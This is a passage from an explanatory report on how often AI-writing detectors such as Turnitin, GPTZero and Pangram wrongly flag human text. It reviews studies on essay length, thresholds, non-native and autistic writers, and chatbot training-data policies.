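Errors were more common in short texts. Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold to best separate human from AI texts in each genre. At those thresholds, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of the Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, but 0.45% of the novel excerpts, which averaged 967. Among restaurant reviews under 50 words, GPTZero flagged 3.3% and Pangram 2.5%. There were only a few dozen of these reviews, so one more error would change the rate by about three points. The pattern still supports Turnitin's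 policy of not scoring texts under 300 words.

The comparison is independent, and the authors declare no financial interest in the detectors. But it can't confirm Turnitin's claim because it included neither Turnitin nor student essays. Novels published before 2000 are also easier to recognize as human writing, since few chatbots write like them unless asked to.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

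The test closest to student writing used university admissions essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The 2022 application deadline fell one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers treated the essays from the first three years as human-written and counted every flag on them as a false positive. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

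Pangram and GPTZero both have a "mixed" label, and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The table shows how much the false-positive rate depends on which labels count as a flag.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged (2020, 2021, 2022) | Applicants with a flagged essay (2020, 2021, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
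| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

Under the strictest definitions, both products had false positive rates below the 1% Turnitin claims. If an admissions office had also treated "mixed" as evidence of AI use, it would have suspected up to 12% of 2022 applicants. A vendor can therefore quote the lower rate while an institution using the same software acts on the higher one.

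False positives accumulate when applicants submit several essays. Pangram flagged 2.8% of essays in 2022, and 11.9% of people who submitted five essays had at least one flagged. If the flags had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 13%, so the false positives were spread over many applicants, with only a slight tendency to fall on the same people.

The share of applicants Pangram flagged, counting "mixed" results, rose from 7.2% in 2021 to 11.9% in 2022. The researchers assume that hardly anyone used a language model in 2022, because the available tools were less accessible than ChatGPT. If some applicants did use one, part of the increase came from correct detections, and the false-positive rate for 2022 was below 11.9%. The dates alone can't show whether they did, which is one reason to prefer test papers from well before 2022.

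File preparation also affects the result. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting marks from the essays before the main analysis. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%) across all six years, 865 of them from "AI" to another label. An instructor who pastes in a whole file, including the assignment question, may get a flag that the student's own words would not produce.

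### Why recent essays are hard to use

The researchers had no way to know who wrote the essays from after 2022. They report that GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of the 2025 applicants, while Pangram's "AI" label did so for 45.9%. In the years before ChatGPT, both detectors had wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average, yet they differed by about ten percentage points on the same 2025 applications.

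Perhaps Pangram missed more AI essays, or GPTZero was more likely to give the "AI" label to drafts that a chatbot had reworded. GPTZero might also make more errors on human writing from 2025 than on writing from 2020. The applicants had all signed a statement that they had not used AI, but that doesn't settle the question, because someone who broke the rule would probably have signed it too. Isley and colleagues think their figures understate AI use because vendors set these detectors to avoid false positives. That is plausible, but the disagreement between the detectors can't prove it.

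To measure false positives on current writing, researchers need new texts whose authorship they know, such as essays from supervised exams. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that large testing programmes have fixed questions, time limits and human essays written under supervision, which makes error rates easier to measure than in open coursework. Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test. Records of the writing process, such as keystrokes and revisions, can also help establish authorship.

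Hao's own experiment, which mainly concerned detection, used two public GRE questions, 200 human essays and 400 essays from each of several OpenAI models. For each model, Hao trained a detector on measures of perplexity and tested it on the other models' essays. Detectors trained on most of the older models identified essays from one another's models well but struggled with essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on all the models' essays did well on every model. Hao reports how well the detectors ranked AI essays above human ones, which doesn't determine a false-positive rate. The test set had only 100 human essays, so each one wrongly flagged would add a percentage point to that rate.

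### Near-perfect rankings with many false positives

A detector can rank AI texts above human ones almost perfectly and still flag many human-written texts. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained several open classifiers on a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. They tested the classifiers on new answers from the same collection and on a second collection, whose AI answers came from another model, Mistral-7B. Half of each test set was human-written.

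They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further as a detector, reached 0.9994 on the first collection, where 1 is perfect. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, it classified 96.8% of the texts correctly. It missed almost no AI texts, so nearly all of its errors were human texts flagged as AI, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6%.

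On the second collection, the classifier's AUROC was still 0.974, but its accuracy of 79.7% implies that it flagged about 40% of the human answers. Another classifier, DeBERTa, flagged about 85% of them. Both collections drew heavily on the same Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations, so the human texts were not very unusual for these detectors. The scores for human texts had risen, but the threshold had not changed. A vendor's test on familiar documents does not protect against this kind of failure.

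Baidya and colleagues trained these research models briefly, so their error rates don't carry over to commercial products. The benchmark is still a useful warning about headline figures, because a detector described as "AUROC 0.99" or "99% accurate" can wrongly flag far more than 1% of human texts.

The same benchmark also tested asking a chatbot's model directly whether AI wrote a text. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly called 106 of 250 human answers in the second collection AI-written. Qwen2.5-7B, given a few labelled examples first, wrongly flagged 132 of 250 human answers in the first collection. These are small models, and the strongest current ones may do better. But Hao warns that asking ChatGPT about an essay typically produces many false positives and false negatives. A chatbot's answer isn't equivalent to a result from a tested detector.

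### Independent tests of Turnitin

Independent tests that include Turnitin are fewer and smaller, and their results often don't include how much human writing was wrongly flagged. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* (2026) tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts: student essays by learners of English, professional human writing, AI-generated texts, and hybrids of human and AI writing. The researchers used each detector's percentage to sort the texts into "Human", "Hybrid" and "AI". According to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), Turnitin's overall accuracy was 61% and Originality.ai's was 69%.

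Turnitin's 61% accuracy covers human, AI and hybrid texts together, so it doesn't show how often human writing was wrongly flagged. If the four kinds of text were equally common, with 48 of each, Turnitin made about 75 errors. It could have misplaced all 48 hybrids and missed 27 AI texts without flagging any human text, or made all 75 errors on the 96 human texts, a false-positive rate of 78%. The recruitment site Academic Jobs reports that both detectors did badly on hybrids, so those probably account for many of the errors. The overall figure is still not enough to confirm or refute Turnitin's claim.

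Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai (2025), in *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism*, tested Turnitin on essays by learners of English, AI texts, paraphrased AI texts, and AI texts that a tool had altered to seem human. They found that its accuracy was above average on plain AI texts, slightly lower after paraphrasing, and much lower on the altered texts. These findings show how someone can avoid detection, but they provide little evidence of how often honest essays are flagged.

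MercoPress also describes an October 2026 review of 90 studies, which found that results varied considerably between detectors. One reason is that researchers choose different texts and count different results as flags. Academic Jobs cites a 2025 analysis of 1,000 neurosurgery abstracts in which GPTZero correctly cleared 99.6% of human abstracts, while tools such as ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 16–30% of human texts. An average would hide these differences between tools.

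To support a claimed false positive rate of "under 1%" with 95% confidence, an outside researcher would need about 300 human essays with none flagged. If any were flagged, the sample would have to be larger. Many small tests therefore couldn't confirm a rate under 1%, though they could reveal a much higher one.

### Figures without a traceable method

Many websites give much higher false-positive rates for Turnitin. AI Free Text Pro's *Turnitin AI Detection* (2026), a blog post, gives 3–8%. Working Educators' *Turnitin AI Detection Review 2026* (2026) gives 15%, from what it describes as 320 essays from 12 schools and universities in the Philadelphia area. Verbixo's *Is Turnitin Actually Accurate?* gives 14%, or 7 of 50 human essays. None of these figures can be traced to a published paper or to data that others could check.

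That doesn't prove them wrong. A test on essays written in class, as Working Educators describes, would be a good way to learn about current students, but readers would need the texts, the dates and the rule for what counted as a flag to judge the result. If a tester counts an essay with an asterisk as flagged, the rate will be higher than Turnitin's for the same essays. Even at face value, Verbixo's 7 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Its table also lists 7 of 15 non-native speakers as wrongly flagged. If those 15 were among the 50, the test found no errors for the other 35 writers, so 14% describes neither group well.

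Some of the sites benefit commercially if Turnitin's error rate looks high. Working Educators promotes a competing detector, and AI Free Text Pro's *Turnitin AI Detector* advises students to reduce false flags by running their drafts through the company's own "humanizer", a tool that rewords text. Turnitin also has a commercial interest, since a low error rate helps it advertise its detector.

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado for advertising its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado had told customers that the detector was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the complaint, its training had prepared it only for academic writing.

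Workado settled, and the commission made the order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers about the settlement. The case decided nothing about other products, but it shows why the choice of test texts matters, since the same model can be adequate for academic abstracts and almost useless for blog posts. Even a well-supported claim of 98% accuracy would not show how many of the errors were false positives.

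### How the threshold trades one error for another

A vendor can always lower its false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but the detector may then miss more AI texts. How many more depends on how far apart its scores for human and AI texts are. In an extreme example from *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested an open RoBERTa detector on abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 76.3% of the human abstracts and detected 98.5% of the AI texts. At 0.9999, it flagged no human abstracts but detected only 1.2% of the AI texts.

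Creanga and Dinu write that they could not find a single threshold that worked well. But they also report an AUROC of 1.000 for this detector on arXiv texts, which would mean that some threshold separates that set almost perfectly. The two results may come from different mixtures of texts. The safest reading is that the default setting was badly wrong for formal prose and the strictest setting made the detector useless. These results don't show how a commercial detector behaves between those two settings.

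Jabarian and Imas set a maximum false-positive rate for commercial detectors, found thresholds that met it, and recorded how many AI texts each detector still caught. The table gives the detection rates for texts by Claude Opus 4.

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 48.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 77.0% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 99.9% |
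| 5% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 99.95% |

GPTZero fell from 97.1% to zero because its scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, and the 14 human texts it got wrong scored as high as the AI texts did. A threshold high enough to clear those 14 texts also cleared every AI text, so an institution using GPTZero could not have reduced its errors on this collection by requiring a higher score. An institution using Originality.ai could have, but only by missing many more AI texts.

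The top row needs some caution because a limit of 0.01% on 1,992 human texts allows no errors. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to report the results. A vendor must set the threshold in advance, and new texts may score differently.

### The limit that no detector can beat

Part of the trade-off comes from the detector and can be reduced by better training, but the rest comes from the texts. If people and chatbots sometimes write the same things, no software can tell from the words alone which of them wrote a given example. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, uses a standard statistical result to show how much error this overlap makes unavoidable.

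Suppose that every essay comes from one of two sources, human or AI, and that we know the probability with which each source produces each possible text. Call these probabilities P_H(x) and P_A(x) for a text x. The total variation distance between the sources is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_H(x) - P_A(x)\right|$$

It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text can come from both. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector's average error is half the sum of its false-positive rate and its miss rate. Schnell shows that this average can't be lower than half of 1 − TV. Since the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, rearranging gives

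$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}$$

A small example shows the reason. Suppose essays come in only four styles, from very irregular to very regular, and the detector's only input is the style.

| Style | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most irregular) | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% |
| 4 (most regular) | 5% | 50% |

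The shares of the four styles differ between human and AI essays by 45, 15, 15 and 45 points. Half the sum is 60 points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6. A detector that flags styles 3 and 4 catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a difference of 60 points. Flagging only style 4 gives rates of 50% and 5%, and flagging styles 2, 3 and 4 gives 95% and 50%, so the difference is 45 points in both cases. Flagging a style increases the difference only if that style is more common among AI essays, so flagging styles 3 and 4 is the best any detector can do by this measure.

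Suppose a university insists on a false-positive rate of 1%. Even style 4, the strongest evidence of AI writing, is only ten times as common among AI essays as among human ones, so the detector can catch at most 10% of AI essays, far below the 61% that the inequality alone would allow. It would reach that limit by flagging one in five style 4 essays at random. When even the strongest evidence is only moderately strong, a detector held to very few false positives can miss most AI essays.

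The inequality can also be used to test a vendor's claim. Turnitin's launch figures, 97% detection with under 1% false positives, can both be true only if TV is more than 0.96 for the texts in question. A TV that high is possible. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram caught 97.8% of the Claude Opus 4 texts at a threshold of 0.5 and flagged none of the 1,992 human texts, so the two kinds of writing overlapped very little in that collection. The limit therefore doesn't mean that detectors must fail on complete, unedited chatbot texts.

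It matters more when the texts are more alike, for example after someone has paraphrased the chatbot's output. Creanga and Dinu's detector reached a difference of only 22 points at its default threshold, but that just shows TV was at least 0.22. A better detector might have separated the same texts much more clearly.

Longer texts usually make detection easier because small differences between AI and human writing add up over many sentences. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, and that sentences are independent. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is only 0.2. A detector that reads 25 sentences and flags the essay if most of them have the feature catches about 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags about 15% of human ones, so TV is about 0.69. With 101 sentences, the rates are about 98% and 2%, and TV is about 0.96.

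Schnell cautions that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but need not make it better. The sentences in an essay are not independent, because a person who writes one conventional sentence is likely to write many more, and a longer essay repeats the same habit. Schnell also notes that there is no single source of human writing, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language all write differently.

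Suppose in the example that 5% of human writers use the feature in 60% of their sentences, as the chatbots do. As essays get longer, the detector makes fewer errors on everyone else, but it assigns these writers' essays an ever higher probability of being written by a chatbot. The false-positive rate therefore falls towards 5% but no lower, and almost all of the remaining false positives are essays by these writers.

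## Whose writing is flagged most often?

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023). The study ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 passed every detector.

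### Why learners' essays looked like AI writing

Liang and colleagues attribute these false positives to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and familiar sentence patterns, so a language model can guess their next word more easily. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others.

To test the idea, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from about 5% to about 57%.

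This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two groups. The American pupils differed from the TOEFL writers in age, schooling and assignment as well as first language, and any of these could have affected the scores. In the experiment, only the wording of the essays changed, while their subject and argument stayed the same. The 11.6% isn't a false-positive rate, however, because ChatGPT had reworded the essays. The detectors were about five times as likely to flag the original essays, which contained no AI wording.

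Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote slightly more predictable abstracts, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 28. But an author's country is a rough guide to their first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, make this objection to a later study that treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, since many of them grew up or trained elsewhere.

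### Replies to the 2023 study

Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small. With 91 essays, chance could move a 61% rate by about ten points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap. A bigger problem is that the essays came from one forum and one kind of test. Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, which was already old. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported that two other detectors had been withdrawn, one run jointly by the education organizations Quill.org and CommonLit and one by OpenAI.

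Turnitin was not among the seven. David Adamson, a scientist at Turnitin, pointed out in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* (2023) that every TOEFL essay had fewer than 150 words, too few for Turnitin to score. He then ran Turnitin's detector on human-written texts from three public collections, with up to 2,000 texts for each combination of writer (native speaker or English learner) and length (150–300 words, or longer). Among texts of at least 300 words, it flagged 1.35% of the learners' and 1.30% of the native speakers', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the shorter texts, the gap was larger and the false-positive rate was significantly above 1%.

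Turnitin repeated the test on about 9,000 texts before releasing its next model in December 2023, and the false positive rates were 0.86% for learners and 0.87% for native speakers. If the two groups were equal in size, a test like this could miss a true gap of about 0.4 percentage points but not one of ten points. The main weakness is that most of the learners' essays were short persuasive or informative pieces like those set in secondary schools. Adamson could not find a comparable public collection of full-length university work by both groups. Turnitin also ran both tests itself, but they are still good evidence that the 61.3% figure doesn't apply to its detector.

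Binoculars, the zero-shot detector that compares two language models, also did well. Hans and colleagues ran it on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English post their writing for feedback, and on grammar-corrected versions of them. It correctly classified 99.67% of each set, wrongly flagging about one essay in 300. Correcting the grammar barely changed the scores. But Binoculars misses much of the writing by newer chatbots, so its low false-positive rate doesn't make it a good detector for schools.

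Schnell describes another counterexample, in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the researchers found no sign of bias against non-native writers. Training a detector on the kind of essay it will check may remove much of this bias.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection systems on student essays and found that essays by English learners were more likely to be classified as AI-written than those by native speakers. According to a summary by Pindrop, the researchers' employer, most of the systems showed this difference, but it was usually small.

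A 2026 systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, found a much larger gap. Across six experimental studies, the median false-positive rate was 55.7% for non-native students and 3.2% for native speakers. The review concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. That may be true for the detectors in those six studies, but the two rates were almost the same in Turnitin's tests. A non-native student's risk depends so heavily on the detector that a single ratio for all of them is misleading.

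The 2023 result remains prominent in policy debates. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), written for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, opens with the 61% figure. Do, who runs an education technology company, argues that detectors make the most errors on writing by people who learned English later, and also cites a study in which the detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be about 2%.

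### The same manuscripts before and after human editing

Comparing groups of writers leaves open whether a gap comes from their English or from some other difference. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They obtained 135,389 texts by non-native authors from the editing company Wordvice, each paired with a version edited by a native-speaking professional. About half were academic papers, and more than a third came from the company's service for admissions documents. Wordvice forbids its editors to rewrite with AI but allows them to use AI tools to catch mechanical errors.

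The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. For the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, they treated every flag as a false positive. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word-probability statistic | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (trained on GPT-2 text) | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
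| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Six of the 13 detectors flagged at least 88% of the originals, and four flagged fewer than 1%. These extremes depend partly on the threshold. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold, 0.5, for all of them. For one of the simple statistics, average word probability, 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. The average manuscript's perplexity was only about 21, so this detector would have flagged almost any fluent English. A rate near 100% therefore shows only that the method is useless at this threshold.

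The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT flag more texts and MAGE flag fewer. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different rates for the same years, including a fall from 21.9% to 8.9% for MAGE, but the rates move in the same direction. Heavier editing generally changed scores more. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in score changes for any detector.

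The detectors that rely most directly on word probabilities gave the edited versions slightly higher AI scores, which complicates the low-perplexity explanation. If non-native writing were simply more predictable, editing by a native speaker should have made it less so, as ChatGPT's vocabulary edits did in the 2023 study. Park and colleagues suggest that editing made the wording more predictable. A small vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, but the grammatical mistakes and odd phrases that an editor removes make it harder. Which effect is larger probably depends on the writer's level of English and the kind of correction.

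Authors who don't know which detector a reader will use therefore can't tell whether paying for a human editor will raise or lower their risk of being flagged. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native authors are flagged more often. It didn't test Turnitin, GPTZero or any other commercial detector, and one of its three authors works for Wordvice, which supplied the texts.

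### Formal, formulaic and repetitive prose

Some of the gap between groups may come from what people are asked to write and the conditions they write in, if prose that follows strict rules gets higher AI scores. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian text, points out that researchers usually look for unfairness in traits of the writer, such as native language or dialect. Learners of English, for example, write many timed essays to a taught template, such as "There are several reasons for this. First, ...". A native speaker following the same template would produce much the same sentences.

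Turnitin's tests fit this idea. In a smaller test, its model flagged 0.86% of learners' essays and 0.87% of native speakers', but it flagged only 0.51% of the 719,877 older student papers in the company's main test. The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of essay, since learners and native speakers were flagged at almost the same rate.

Turnitin lists three kinds of human writing that its detector sometimes flags by mistake: text with little variation in structure, text that repeats itself word for word, and text that paraphrases a source without developing new ideas. It advises instructors to consider this when such work gets a high score. Summaries, reflective logs with fixed headings and reports that restate a finding in several places could fit these descriptions.

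Academic writing in a second language can combine several of these features. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) examines manuscripts by a single author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. The researchers checked each manuscript for low perplexity, little variation between sentences, many stock phrases, consistent formality and a narrow vocabulary. A rule based on the frequency of these features flagged 62% of the manuscripts, and a rule requiring at least three of them together flagged 38%. Both rules were simulated, and the researchers chose the author because of the earlier flags, so the percentages are not error rates for any real detector.

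Trained classifiers may share this weakness. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) proposes that they mostly measure how typical a text is, much as zero-shot detectors do. In its tests, a simple classifier built on an unaltered language model matched or beat Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, in 18 of 20 settings. On this view, developers can't fully remove the bias against typical human prose, because detectors also rely on typicality to catch AI text.

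Two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In Park and colleagues' study, the detectors MAGE and RADAR responded to editing in the opposite direction from the word-probability statistics, so they must also have responded to something else. Pangram's developers removed nearly all of their classifier's false positives on Wikipedia articles, which are formal and fairly uniform, by training it on its own mistakes. Typical prose is harder to classify, but how much harder depends on the detector's training.

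### Why short texts are riskier

Adamson's texts of 150 to 300 words drew more false positives, as did the short reviews described earlier. Turnitin's explanation is that a short sample may not contain enough signal. Short texts also draw more false positives in a simple model of a perplexity detector.

Suppose the surprisal of words in a person's writing has a standard deviation of 3 bits, and a detector flags any text whose average surprisal is at least 0.3 bits below that person's usual level. If the words vary independently, the average over 100 words has a standard deviation of 3 / √100, or 0.3 bits, so the detector would flag about 16% of the person's 100-word texts by chance. Over 900 words, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 bits, and the detector would flag only about 0.1% of texts.

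A second writer might average 0.2 bits lower because of a smaller vocabulary. The same threshold is only 0.1 bits below this writer's average, so it would flag about 37% of their 100-word texts and 16% of their 900-word texts. Longer texts lower the risk for both writers, but it remains far higher for the second. With a lower threshold, both might rarely be flagged at 900 words, which may be why Turnitin found no gap between learners and native speakers in its longer texts.

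Detectors make the most mistakes on short texts, so they are poorly suited to checking discussion posts, short-answer responses or a single suspicious paragraph that an instructor pastes into a free tool.

### Does the subject matter?

There is little direct evidence on how false-positive rates differ between academic disciplines. Schnell suggests that technical fields may produce more predictable prose because they encourage standard phrasing, but gives no measurements. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mentions an earlier study in medical informatics in which false-positive rates reached 8% for some types of journal. That figure is second-hand and concerns detectors available in 2023.

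When asked whether its detector might be biased against particular subjects, Turnitin says its training sample included less common ones, such as anthropology, geology and sociology. It gives no error rates by subject in that answer, although it tests each model on hundreds of thousands of old student papers and could presumably calculate them. A law or chemistry department therefore has no published figure for its subject to compare with Turnitin's overall claim of a false positive rate under 1%. The department could produce one by running its students' pre-ChatGPT essays through the detector, if it still has them.

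### Autistic writers and other groups

Many autistic people report false accusations of AI use. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe a professor whose emails someone mistook for a chatbot's, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. They also cite two researchers, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, who ran their own writing through several detectors, found high false-positive rates, and wondered whether their neurodivergence was a factor. These accounts show that people worry about false accusations, but not how common the accusations are.

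Chambers and Kelley tested OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text on 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

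With so many posts, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to about one extra false flag per 200 posts. Its cause is unclear. Perplexity and sentence variation were about the same in the two groups, or slightly higher in the autism forums, so the usual explanation that low values lead to false flags doesn't fit. The forums also discuss different subjects, which could have contributed. The researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. They think mistakes in sorting people this way may have hidden a larger gap, but the data can't confirm it.

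The choice of detector also limits the result. It flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts, but an OpenAI detector of the same type flagged 93.1% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. Differences in genre, or in how the two teams set up the detector, may explain the gap. Either way, the detector's results are a poor guide to whether Turnitin or GPTZero would flag an autistic student's essay.

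In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on school essays labelled with each student's disability status. They work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. Their discussion implies that higher "recall" means fewer human essays wrongly flagged, but other passages use the word for detecting AI text. If the first reading is right, three of the detectors wrongly flagged students with disabilities more often, by 1, 3 and 18 percentage points, while the fourth flagged them less often, by 11 points. The label covers all disabilities together, so we can't tell from these figures whether students with ADHD, dyslexia or autism are at greater risk.

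Results for race and income are similarly mixed. Stowe and colleagues found that the systems were more likely to classify essays as AI-written if they were by non-White rather than White learners of English, and less likely if they were by economically disadvantaged students. Their human judges were poor at spotting AI writing but showed no significant bias on these traits. Teachers may behave differently when they know the student. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of White and Latino teenagers. The survey counted accusations whether or not a detector had prompted them.

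## Will a detector flag an essay because a chatbot was trained on it?

Writers have more control over whether they show an essay to a chatbot than over their first language or the style an assignment demands. A student who writes an essay alone, pastes it into ChatGPT to ask whether the argument is clear, and submits the original unchanged may worry that ChatGPT has been trained on the essay and that a detector will mistake the student's sentences for ChatGPT's.

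That could happen only if four things were all true:

1. The chatbot company trains a model on the conversation.
2. The training makes the essay's wording noticeably more predictable to that model.
3. The detector relies on that model, directly or indirectly.
4. The essay becomes predictable enough to cross the detector's threshold.

Language models memorize some texts, and at least one detector flags a few famous human-written texts partly for this reason. A model is unlikely to memorize a single student's essay that well, and schools' detectors don't use the chatbot's own model to measure how predictable a text is.

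### Which chats companies train on

A chatbot's model doesn't change while it processes an essay. The essay can affect the model only if the company later trains it on the conversation. A chatbot that mentions last week's essay to the same user is probably drawing on saved chats or notes, a feature OpenAI calls "Memory" that has a separate setting.

The table shows the main rules for the three best-known chatbots, as they stood between August and November 2026. The settings for personal accounts come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

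| Chatbot | Personal account | How to opt out | School account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free, Plus and Pro accounts share chats for training by default | Under Settings, Data controls, turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | No training on ChatGPT Edu chats by default |
| Gemini (Google) | Google trains on chats and uploaded files while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" | No training of generative models on chats or files |
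| Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic trains on chats if the user allows it | Under Settings, Privacy, turn off "Help Improve our AI models" | No training of generative models on student data by default |

Google adds that human reviewers don't read chats from school accounts, and it repeats the promise in a guide for school administrators (Google, 2026). Anthropic makes its promise in *Navigating AI in education together*, an overview for schools and universities. These rules depend on the account, so a student who logs into a personal ChatGPT account on a university laptop is covered by the rules for personal accounts.

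The opt-outs have exceptions, and the feedback button is the one most likely to affect students. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if someone rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. With "Keep activity" off, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, along with any feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, and the company keeps rated conversations for up to five years.

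Opting out also does little about past chats. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations. Anthropic stops using stored chats in future training runs but leaves them in models it has already trained or begun to train. It promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* that deleted conversations won't go into future training. Once Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google's settings also don't control the use of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

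ChatGPT and Gemini have "temporary" chats and Claude has "incognito" chats, which the companies won't use to improve their models. OpenAI may still keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons, and saving one turns it into an ordinary chat. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours.

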